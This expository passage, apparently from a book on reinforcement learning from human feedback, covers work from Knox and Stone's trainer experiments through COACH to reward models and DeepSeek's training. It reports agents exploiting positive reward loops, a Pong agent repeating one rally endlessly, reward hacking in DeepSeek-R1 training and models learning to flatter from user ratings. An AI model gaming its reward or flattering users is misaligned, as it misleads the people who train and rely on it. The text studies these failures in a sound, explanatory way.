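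Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried letting the task continue after the robot reached the water. The robot went back to the start, so finishing no longer ended its chance to earn reward. In the earlier example, the agent could now repeat the six-step route to the goal, which at γ = 0.99 is worth about 246, compared with 50 for the circle.

The change works because it cancels the effect of a trainer's overall generosity. If a trainer adds one point to every step, then at γ = 0.99 every endless run gains 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, and their order stays the same. If reaching the goal ends the run, the six-step route gains only 5.9 while the circle still gains 100. Adding the same number to every reward therefore doesn't affect the agent's preferences in a task that never ends, but can reverse them in one that does. The change doesn't protect against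 a trainer who favours the wrong behaviour. The six-step route earns 15 in all, or 2.5 per step, so a circle earning 3 per step would still be better at γ = 0.99.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with this change and analysed 107 trainers. Success was now about equally high at every discount factor below 1. Mostly positive feedback no longer harmed the agents' performance, and at discount factors of 0.9 and below, the more successful agents had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward. Knox and Stone describe the agents with a discount factor of 0.99 as the first to learn successfully from live human reward while looking far ahead.

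Knox and Stone also took the agents that had learned to reach the water and started them from each of ten squares off the usual path. Of the 19 agents with γ at 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. When the researchers then blocked the path two squares before the water, nine of the 19 found a way round. Only one of 14 agents with γ at 0.9 and one of 12 with γ at 1 did so, and none with γ below 0.9 did. The agents with γ at 0.99 had apparently learned something about the goal itself and not just a fixed route, although some may also have explored more of the grid during training.

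### Where letting the task carry on falls short

An agent can update all 30 squares of a small grid 40 times per step, but a realistic task has far too many states for that. Most learning programs concentrate their updates on states near the current one. Knox and Stone built a version of their agent that did this and tested it on the same grid with a continuing task.

This agent took much longer to first reach the water, a median of 250 steps instead of 70, probably again because the trainer approved so often. All values start at 0, so when the trainer mostly approves, the squares near the agent soon have positive values while distant squares stay at 0. The agent then chooses familiar squares over new ones, and it can't learn what the trainer would approve of near the water until it has been there.

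A designer could start every square with a high value to encourage exploration. But an agent that explored widely would seem to ignore its trainer, who might become confused or give up. Knox and Stone thought moderately high starting values might help, but didn't test them.

Their last grid experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water. The agent that updated every square did best when the task carried on, but when the task ended at the water or the pit, it did worse than the agent that updated mainly nearby squares. Knox and Stone suspect that the second agent, a weaker planner, was less able to find the loops that earned more reward than reaching the goal. Better planning can therefore make an agent less useful if the reward favours the wrong behaviour.

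Results in Mountain Car were similar. When Knox and Stone made the task continuing, performance improved at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, but it was still poor above 0.9. They recommended short horizons for practical use at the time, and far-sighted agents in continuing tasks as a subject for research.

### Why dogs seldom get stuck in a loop

Dogs can encounter positive circuits too. The dog at the cupboard, for example, could step back and earn its cheese again. Yet dogs usually learn to complete what their trainers teach them, even though food training might be expected to create many such loops. Knox and Stone didn't study animals, and the dog experiments didn't look for loops, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

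One is that a dog gets full. Suppose each treat is worth only 90% as much to the dog as the one before, and the dog doesn't discount for time at all. A loop that gives 0.5 per step is then worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 and so on, or 5 in total, while the direct route in the earlier example is worth 10.0. These are the same totals as at γ = 0.9, so loss of appetite would keep the dog from preferring the loop, much as a short horizon does for a program. A program's reward doesn't lose value in this way unless the designer builds that in.

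Another is that, as Knox and Stone point out, an animal that finishes one activity is usually free to earn reward from another. A dog that lies down on its mat can expect more training, a walk or a meal, so reaching the goal rarely ends its chances of reward. Dog training is therefore more like the grid in which the robot returned to the start.

The trainer can also stop giving food for the early steps, as in shaping. The fixed models in the Mountain Car experiment kept rewarding the same actions however often the car repeated them, whereas a sensible owner would stop. In the live grid experiment, people could withhold reward, and the program counted a silent step as zero. But silence could only bring a loop's total down towards zero, and at γ = 1 any positive total was still worth more than finishing. A dog also spends effort on every lap, so once the treats stop, walking back and forth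 leaves it worse off even without a punishment.

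## Feedback as a comment on the learner's current behaviour

Positive circuits trap a learner only if it treats approval as something to collect. An owner who calls "good dog" as the dog trots up the garden path usually means that the dog is going the right way. A dog that understood the words that way would have no reason to go back and do it again.

Anyone who builds a program to learn from people has to decide what a person's reward is, and researchers disagree. They have built programs on at least three assumptions:

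| What the program assumes a reward is | What it does after praise for a step towards the house |
|---|---|
| A quantity to maximise | Looks for the route that collects the most praise, even if it never arrives |
| A label on an action | Predicts praise for that step from that spot, and takes whichever step has the highest prediction |
| A message from someone with a goal in mind | Works out which behaviour the person probably wants, and does that |

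TAMER treats reward as a label on the learner's current behaviour, whereas Knox and Stone's far-sighted agents treated it as a quantity to accumulate. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Social is special* that psychologists usually assume a teacher's rewards work through the same learning that connects any act with a pleasant result. Whether reward is treated as a label or a quantity makes no difference when the learner has only one decision to make, such as which of two levers to press, but it matters when one action leads to another.

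### Rewards for what comes next

The simulated kitchen mentioned earlier gave early evidence that people use reward to send messages. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach its cook, Sophie, to bake a cake. Players dragged the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1. If they clicked on an object first, the reward was supposed to be about that object. This distinction had no effect on the program, and the researchers included it only to see what people meant.

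The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Leaving it there did not merit a reward, so they were presumably telling her to use it next. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had used last. Many players said in interviews that they had tried to direct her attention.

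The program credited every reward to what Sophie had just done. If a player rewarded the bowl as a hint just after she had pointlessly put the spoon back on the shelf, the program would learn that putting the spoon back was a good idea. Many players noticed that rewards for objects "did not seem to be working" and stopped giving them.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the program so that it could use guidance. A second group of people then taught it, and it learned significantly better on several measures. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey by Najar and Chetouani (2020), also separates guidance, which is about future actions, from feedback, which is about past ones. Dog trainers make the same distinction, using a lure for guidance and a click for feedback.

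### Teaching a virtual dog to reach the house

Players in the kitchen had one channel for everything, so some confusion was likely. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task to separate rewards meant as messages from rewards meant as incentives. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three garden and has to reach the house in the top right by going two squares up and then two right. The other four squares are flowerbeds.

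A person who praises every correct move and scolds every wrong one creates a positive circuit, a loop in which the dog gains more reward than it loses. The dog can go up, up and right along the path, down and down through the flowers, then left to where it began. The person praises the three moves along the path and the last move, which takes the dog out of the flowers, and scolds the other two. If praise counts as 0.5 and a scolding as −0.5, the lap earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. A dog that maximised reward would keep doing laps, while one that treated praise as a comment on its behaviour would learn the correct move from each square and go home.

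In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online watched 24 different dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move in the garden. They responded to each move on a sliding scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to 1 (a few treats), with doing nothing in the middle. Their responses to the moves in the lap added up to 1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 people. Thirty-five of the 39 also said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they weren't assuming that dogs care only about the next moment.

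About two fifths of the people rewarded the dog's right moves and punished its wrong ones. A similar number rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. A dog rewarded this way could earn endless praise by pacing back and forth. Only one person gave rewards in a pattern suited to a reward-maximising dog.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) includes these results in a longer series of experiments. Because the scale may have mixed physical rewards with words, one new experiment separated them. Forty people could choose only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and another forty only scoldings and praise. In the first group, 36 people created at least one positive circuit, as did 35 in the second.

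People might still remove the circuits once a dog has learned the route. To test this, the researchers had 37 people train a dog whose improvement was in fact scripted. After two perfect days the dog walked the six-step lap, and 24 of them still gave it a positive total. In a version with seven perfect days, the total averaged only about 0.2, which could have been chance. By then, rewards for the correct steps had declined but not disappeared.

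The last three experiments used programs that really learned. Each had 180 participants, 30 for each of six programs. Four programs maximised reward in different ways, and two treated reward as evidence about what the teacher wanted. One of these two started with every possible set of moves equally likely. Three squares allow two moves, four allow three and the centre allows four, so there were 2³ × 3⁴ × 4 = 2,592 sets. Each reward or punishment made some sets more likely and others less likely.

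People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting a program into the house if it treated reward as evidence, as two of them did. The others often stayed outside and collected praise. Those that planned from a map of the garden were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, so programs that were better at maximising reward did worse. People had the same trouble when the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

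A simulated teacher taught all six programs the task by punishing steps backwards or into the flowers and rewarding only arrival at the house. But people did not reduce their rewards for intermediate steps when a program exploited those rewards, and they gave slightly more reward to the programs that planned.

These experiments show clearly that people don't reward in a way that suits a reward maximiser. They are weaker evidence about what people intend, because designing incentives that nobody can exploit is hard, and ten short game days may not be enough to work out what has gone wrong. Knox and Stone's trainers did seem to adapt, since they punished far-sighted agents more. Both results could be right, because Ho and colleagues looked specifically at rewards for correct steps, which a person can leave unchanged while punishing mistakes more harshly.

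Evidence also comes from people who receive feedback. Ho and colleagues describe earlier studies in which learners took praise as a bad sign if they thought the teacher already knew how able they were. Praise for an easy task can imply that the teacher expected little. Punishment may work similarly. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that sends a message but causes the offender no loss to be as effective as one that causes a loss.

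Ho and colleagues argue that dogs probably do understand feedback as a message, because people who teach this way would otherwise fail with real dogs. They add that dogs, unlike wolves, respond to signs of communication such as eye contact. The argument is not strong, since a dog could avoid endless laps for simpler reasons, such as a full stomach or an owner who stops handing out treats. Ho and colleagues also point out that reward can't be a purely arbitrary sign. If it were, a teacher could just as easily use shocks to mean "right" and biscuits to mean "wrong".

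### What silence means

If feedback is a message, a lack of feedback can be one too. When a dog is used to getting food for sitting, getting none starts to extinguish the behaviour. TAMER ignores missing feedback and carries on as before. Knox and Stone's planning agent treated it as a reward of zero, which gradually weakened what the agent had learned.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) started from the fact that silence means different things from different trainers. Some trainers praise good moves and say nothing about bad ones, while others scold mistakes and say nothing about good moves. Their program, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), takes these habits into account when it treats each response as evidence about the behaviour the trainer wants.

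In a simplified case, the program assigns equal probability to an action being right or wrong, and the trainer never praises a mistake or scolds a correct action. The program acts, and the trainer says nothing.

| Trainer | Praises right actions | Scolds wrong actions | Chance that the action was right, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 90% | 20% | 11% |
| Mostly scolds | 20% | 90% | 89% |
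| Does both equally | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first trainer would be silent after 10% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones, so the chance that an action met with silence was right is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. The second trainer's numbers are reversed, so the chance is 89%. The third trainer's silence gives the program no information, and TAMER's policy of ignoring silence is exactly right only in that case.

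The dog owners Browne filmed gave neither praise nor food after 58% of correct responses. If such an owner never scolded and the dog was right half the time, silence would be weak evidence of a mistake. The chance that the dog had been right would be 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 1), or about 37%.

The designer doesn't have to know these habits beforehand, because SABL can estimate them during training. According to Ho and colleagues, people found programs that treat feedback as a signal in this way easier to teach. But *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) points out that SABL, like TAMER, assumes that a trainer judges an action the same way regardless of how the learner currently behaves. A trainer who praises a new trick and goes quiet once the learner has mastered it breaks that assumption. If SABL has estimated that this trainer mostly praises,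 it will treat the silence as evidence that the trick was wrong.

### Reward that comes only sometimes

Animal trainers can reduce feedback without losing the behaviour if they do it gradually. A trainer might first feed a dog for every sit, then for about every second sit, and later for about one in five, at unpredictable moments. Psychologists call this intermittent reinforcement.

A common explanation is that such behaviour fades slowly because the dog takes longer to notice that the food has stopped. If every sit has earned food, the first sit without it is unusual. If each sit has a one-in-five chance of earning food, any ten sits in a row have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of earning none, so a run of ten unrewarded sits is not unusual.

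A simple learning program does the opposite. Suppose it keeps an estimate of the reward for sitting, moves the estimate halfway towards each new result, and stops sitting when the estimate falls below 2. If every sit has earned 10, the estimate starts at 10 and falls to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 once the reward stops, so the program quits after three unrewarded sits. If only half the sits earned 10, the estimate starts at about 5 on average, and the program quits after two. It keeps no record of how irregularly the reward comes, only of how much to expect. To persist as an animal does, it would also need to estimate the trainer's habits, roughly as SABL does.

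None of the training methods described so far uses intermittent reward to make behaviour last. Most have little need for it, because a designer can switch learning off once the program behaves well, which a trainer can't do with a dog. Leaving learning on in TAMER has nearly the same effect, because the program doesn't change what it has learned when it gets no feedback. Programs that treat feedback as reward and keep learning are more likely to have trouble when feedback declines. MacGlashan and colleagues mention one that learned how to behave in an online chat room from its users' reactions, and ran into difficulties as the users gave less feedback over time.

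### The same step, praised and scolded

Trainers often give less feedback as training goes on, but they may just be tired, so the decline doesn't show that their judgement depends on the learner. Feedback doesn't always decline, either. In the kitchen study, Thomaz and colleagues expected people to lose interest, but rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. The researchers think players gave more rewards once they realised that Sophie was learning.

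MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether people judge the same step differently for different learners. People recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The experimenters told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

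Each person then watched three runs and responded to every step on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two runs, the dog behaved as its description suggested. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared how the three groups responded to the first step of this third run, which was the same for everyone.

| How the dog behaved before | Average response | Median response |
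|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers whose dog used to walk on the green squares mildly approved of the step, while the other two groups disapproved. The bad-dog group differed significantly from each of the others, which did not differ reliably from each other. Responses varied a lot within each group. Trainers had also been told in advance how good their dog was, so they may have paid more attention to its level than an ordinary trainer would. Even so, the result is direct evidence against a fixed label, because the step, the square and the goal were the same for all three groups.

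### Measuring a step against the learner's habits

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage. It is the difference between the value of taking an action and the value the learner can expect if it follows its usual policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the learner's current behaviour. V(s) is the average of these values, weighted by how often the learner chooses each action.

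Suppose a learner can choose between three actions worth 0, 5 and 10. Its habits at this point don't affect what happens afterwards, so the values stay the same throughout training.

| What the learner usually does | V | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes each equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
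| Always takes the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action gets feedback of +5 when the learner is stuck on the worst action, and −5 once the learner has mastered the best. This resembles a dog trainer's rising criterion, but nobody has to decide when to raise it. The column for the best action shows why praise declines. That action gets +10 when it is a surprise, +5 when the learner takes it a third of the time, and 0 once it is routine. The size of the feedback also shows how much a change matters, so a trainer can give a big reward for a breakthrough and a small one for a slight improvement.

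For the virtual dogs, the formula is only a rough model of how people's feedback depended on the learner's behaviour. It correctly predicts approval when the dog had behaved badly before and disapproval when it had behaved well. But when a dog always takes the alright route, the first step of that route has an advantage of 0, because it is what the dog usually does. People gave that step an average of −18.3, the harshest of all. Perhaps they were impatient with a dog that wasn't improving, or judged it partly against the best route.

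### A person in place of the critic

Many reinforcement learning programs have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values. After each step, the critic calculates the prediction error described in the section on clickers, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. On average, the prediction error for an action equals its advantage. If people's feedback is also close to the advantage, it can replace the critic's prediction error.

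MacGlashan and colleagues built a method on this idea and called it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). The program has no value function and doesn't predict reward. It stores a preference for each action, and stronger preferences give higher probabilities. If it takes an action that it had been choosing with probability π and receives feedback f, it changes that action's preference by

α × f × (1 − π)

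where α sets the size of the change. Every other action's preference moves the opposite way, by α × f times its own probability. Suppose three actions are equally likely, α is 0.5, and the trainer gives +1. The chosen action's preference rises by 0.33 and the other two fall by 0.17 each. The probability of the chosen action goes from 33% to about 45%.

If the feedback equals the advantage, the program's behaviour provably improves until no small change would make it better. But a trainer can't see the program's probabilities and has to estimate them by watching, which people seem able to do. In one of the experiments with scripted dogs, Ho and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings of the dog's ability and its true ability.

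This rule also works when the trainer is generous. If a person gives +1 for everything, each of the three actions gains 0.33 when the program takes it and loses 0.17 when the program takes either of the others. If the program takes each action once, these changes cancel out, apart from rounding (0.33 − 0.17 − 0.17 ≈ 0). Equal praise for every action adds noise but on average doesn't push the program towards any of them, so it can't create a positive circuit.

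Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, predicted that a rule of this kind would make settled behaviour hard to correct, but they didn't test it. Suppose the program has two actions and takes the wrong one 99% of the time. With α at 0.5, the first feedback of −1 for that action changes each preference by only 0.005. After ten such responses, the program would still take the wrong action about 98.9% of the time.

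Najar and colleagues use a similar method without the factor (1 − π), so each scolding lowers the preference by the full 0.5. After ten scoldings, the program would take the wrong action only 40% of the time. However, equal praise for every action no longer cancels out, because the program's most frequent action receives the most praise and becomes even more frequent.

### A robot, a ball and a lure

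MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds: move forwards, move backwards, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer gave feedback using a game controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. As with TAMER, the robot learned nothing from moments when the trainer gave no feedback.

To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applied each signal to the robot's action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and to the actions before it. For the +1 and −1 buttons, the effect shrank by 5% with each step further back, so an action one second further back got about a fifth of the full effect. The effect of the +4 button shrank much more slowly, and an action ten seconds further back still got 97%. The trainer could therefore comment on what the robot had just done or reward a whole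 performance.

The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes:

- It followed a pink ball.
- It approached the ball when it was far away and backed off when it was near.
- It hid from the ball by backing away when it was near and turning away when it was far.
- It went back and forth between the ball and a cylinder with an orange top.
- It drove to the cylinder and stopped there.

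For the last of these, the trainer used luring, a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4, which rewarded the whole approach. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. Yoon's legged robot also learned by following a lure, but it copied the direction to the lure at every step. Here, the robot learned to repeat the approach from a reward at the end.

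TAMER learned the first three behaviours but neither of the last two. It couldn't learn from the lure because it credits a signal only to behaviour in the last fraction of a second. After the trainer taught it what to do about the cylinder, it also lost part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course.

The researchers used a simple case to show why. They first taught TAMER to stay still when it saw the ball, using many quick rewards that added up to a large signal. Then they taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they put both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it started moving.

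TAMER treats each signal as the correct value of a prediction. Suppose it predicts 5 for staying and 4 for moving forward. The single reward for staying counts as 1, which is 4 less than predicted. If TAMER corrects half of the error, the prediction for staying falls to 3, and moving forward now has the higher prediction. A small reward therefore acts as criticism whenever TAMER predicted a large one, whereas in COACH any positive signal makes the action more likely. People's praise shrinks as a learner improves, so a TAMER trainer would do better to stop praising than to praise more faintly.

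The trials show that COACH can work on a real robot at speed, but they are not a fair comparison. The trainer had co-written the paper, knew how the program used each signal, and deliberately used strategies that suited it. The comparison was also qualitative, with no count of repeated attempts or failures. A better test would give both programs to people who had built neither and let them find out which kind of feedback worked.

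### Later versions and rivals

The idea has since spread to larger networks. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) lists a version that trains a deep neural network in a simulated navigation task, treating human feedback as advantage. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also find some evidence that guidance about what to try next is the most natural and efficient help a person can give, which fits what Sophie's players were trying to do.

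Najar and colleagues combined the two kinds of help in one system. Their robot learned from a fixed task reward, a teacher's judgements of right and wrong, and gestures such as pointing left. It had to learn what each gesture meant from which actions turned out well when the teacher made it, and then used the gesture to choose actions in other places. In simulation and on a real robot, the gestures sped up learning and reduced the number of signals the teacher had to give.

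Other researchers doubt that any single way of using feedback is best everywhere. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that could use a person's judgement to steer its next action, briefly replace its policy, add to its reward or adjust its value estimates. It tried all four methods and came to favour whichever scored highest in the task. In a small version of Pac-Man and a pole-balancing task, it did well against programs that used only one method. But it needs a score from the task to compare the methods, so it can't choose between them this way when the trainer is the only source of reward.

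Pref-GUIDE, the 2025 method described earlier, handles a changing standard in the opposite way to COACH. It compares only nearby moments, which removes most of the effect of the learner's progress on the ratings, whereas COACH uses that effect to learn how the latest action compares with the learner's habits. Removing the effect makes more sense if the program stores ratings and learns from them repeatedly, because a rating of an early attempt may be wrong once the learner has improved. For instance, people whose dogs had behaved badly mildly approved of the first step of the alright route, so the program would store that step as good. A program that later found the shortest route could then learn from the stored rating to take the detour instead.

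## Ratings and comparisons in the training of language models

TAMER and COACH both need a person to give feedback while the program practises. That is manageable for a robot that learns to follow a ball in two minutes, but many programs need thousands of hours of practice, too many for a person to watch. Developers can instead collect the judgements separately. They show people recordings of what the program did, train a reward model to predict how people will judge them, and use its predictions as feedback while the program practises.

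### From a live trainer to a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that learning from human feedback could work on hard tasks. They considered COACH infeasible for Atari games because it learns only while the trainer is giving feedback. TAMER, like their own system, learns a model of the trainer's judgements, but Knox and Stone had used it on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues say that they followed the basic approach of Riad Akrour's group, which had asked people to compare whole performances, and that they took their method of asking for comparisons from Aaron Wilson's group. The modern reward model therefore resembles TAMER but comes directly from research on comparisons.

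Three processes run at once in their system. The program practises, trying to collect as much predicted reward as it can over time, whereas TAMER looks only at the next signal. The system picks pairs of short clips from the practice and sends them to a person, who says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The reward model keeps adjusting to all the answers so far.

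Programs trained with 700 comparisons from people learned eight simulated robotics tasks nearly as well as programs that received the true reward. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, in less than an hour. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the program learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. It beat a standard program trained on the game's own score in the driving game Enduro, because people favoured any progress towards passing another car, much as an animal trainer rewards partial success.

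People judged less than 1% of what the programs did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for one Atari game, five hours of labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost about $25.

People have to keep judging new behaviour as the learner changes, though they no longer have to watch all of it. When the researchers used only comparisons collected at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the goal. A program trained on it to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

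### Why people compared short clips

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. They also tested whether a program learns more easily from comparisons than from scores, using a computer that always judged by the true reward. In the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

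Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which the time to answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, which had compared whole performances, using less than ten times as much human time.

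A recording also solves the problem that TAMER's delay model was built for, because a person can think for five seconds and the judgement is still attached to the right clip. A single comparison doesn't show which moment of the clip determined the judgement, but the reward model can learn this from many comparisons.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The reward model gives every step a score, and the score of a clip, r, is the sum over its steps. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

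P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve from the section on reward shaping. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of answers will favour A.

Training adjusts the model to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The error for one comparison is −ln of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. The correction raises the score of the chosen clip and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the clip that was not chosen. A surprising answer therefore changes the scores more (0.73 times the step size) than an expected one (0.27 times).

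People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which changes the predicted probability P of an answer to 0.9P + 0.05. The adjusted probability can never exceed 95%, so a mistake on an easy pair has a limited effect on the model.

For a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. The reward model takes the prompt and one answer as input and gives the whole answer a single score.

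### What comparisons did to generosity

People who train programs live approve more than they disapprove, and a far-sighted program can exploit this by going round in circles. A comparison leaves no room for that kind of generosity. If the judge likes everything and adds a constant c to both scores, then

σ((r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

and the constant disappears.

When a clip's score is the sum of the scores for its steps, adding a constant to every step leaves the comparison unchanged only if the two clips are equally long. Suppose clips A and B, each 20 steps long, score 12 and 10, which gives A an 88% chance of winning. Adding 1 to every step makes the scores 32 and 30, and the chance is still 88%. If A had scored 12 over 25 steps, the same change would make the scores 37 and 30, and A's chance would rise to 99.9%. In general, adding c to every step changes the gap between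 the scores by c times the difference in length.

When the clips being compared are the same length, adding a constant to the score for every step doesn't change which clip scores higher, so the comparisons can't determine that constant. The same answers fit a reward model that gives every step a positive score and one that gives every step a negative score. But the program being trained adds up these scores over a whole run, and if it can end the run early, the constant affects whether it gets a higher total by finishing quickly or by prolonging the run.

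Christiano and colleagues did two things that prevent this. They shifted the predicted rewards to average zero, noting that the comparisons left the rewards' overall level "underdetermined". They also removed endings that depended on the program's behaviour, because the program could learn about the task from them. A simulated robot that fell over, for example, got a penalty instead of a fresh start. Removing these endings also stops a constant added to every reward from mattering, as in Knox and Stone's continuing grid task.

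A language model that gets one score per answer avoids the problem more simply. The constant cancels even if one answer is ten times as long as the other, because nothing accumulates from step to step. A bias toward long answers does not cancel, because it favours one answer over the other. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek addressed this bias in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by using preferred and rejected answers of comparable length in its training data.

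### People, models and automatic checks in 2026

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three kinds of reinforcement learning for language models, which differ in where the reward comes from. In the first, a reward model predicts human preferences. In the second, a program checks the answer, for instance against a known solution. In the third, another language model judges how well the answer meets each criterion in a rubric. Rubrics extend training to tasks with no single right answer, but the judge's accuracy limits the quality of the reward.

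DeepSeek has described its methods in unusual detail, and two of its reports show how the mix changed:

| | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek-V4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, code and other checkable tasks | Rules and test cases | Rules and test cases |
| Open-ended tasks | Reward models, the one for helpfulness trained on 66,000 comparisons by an earlier DeepSeek model | The model itself, judging answers by rubrics |
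| Direct human feedback | Mostly example answers for tasks without a reliable reward | A "minimal" set of annotations |

For R1's comparisons, the earlier model judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. It used these preference scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops reward models of this kind. Instead, the model being trained also judges the answers, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scores very robust, but when judging, a model could overlook the same mistakes it tends to make when answering.

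At DeepSeek, automatic checks supply most of the reward for reasoning, models judge much of the rest, and people do little of the scoring. These reports don't give enough detail to calculate exact shares, and other companies may use a different mix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its reasoning models o1 and o3. Developers can also train models on their users' ratings, but this may teach a model to flatter.

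The number of answers a model writes during training explains much of the shift from human raters to automatic rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model trained only with automatic rewards, wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A person working nonstop would need about ten years to rate them at one a minute.

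### One score for a long answer

Recordings removed the trainer's reaction time, but scoring whole answers brought back a longer delay. By the end of its training, R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens (short pieces of text) before its answer was scored. Suppose it works through a problem in ten steps, makes its first mistake in the seventh, and gets the wrong answer. The training makes all ten steps less likely, including the six good ones. The same problem arises when a dog gets food for sitting after it has already stood up.

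A reinforcement learning program can make its own clicks by learning the value of intermediate states. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long a standard method for language models, trains a second model to estimate these values. This value model is usually about as large as the language model itself, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that uses fewer computing resources by omitting the value model. It gives every token in an answer the same credit.

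Even so, R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had rewarded those habits separately. Late feedback evidently does less harm if the learner has an accurate judge and can make millions of attempts, far more than a dog owner could run or reward.

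### Marking each step of a solution

The nearest thing to a click for a language model is a judgement on each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step might be correct but misleading. In most of the work, people stopped at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

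The researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the chance that each step is correct. They multiplied these chances to get a score for the whole solution. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model using only whether each solution reached the right final answer. They then used each model to pick the best of many solutions to each new problem. The process model's choices were right for 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems.

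On recent exams that the underlying language model could not have seen, each method chose from 100 solutions per question:

| | Questions | Process model | Outcome model | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics competitions | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

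The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. To correct for this, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on the same solutions, using the large process model instead of people to label them. Step-by-step feedback still gave clearly better results at every amount of data.

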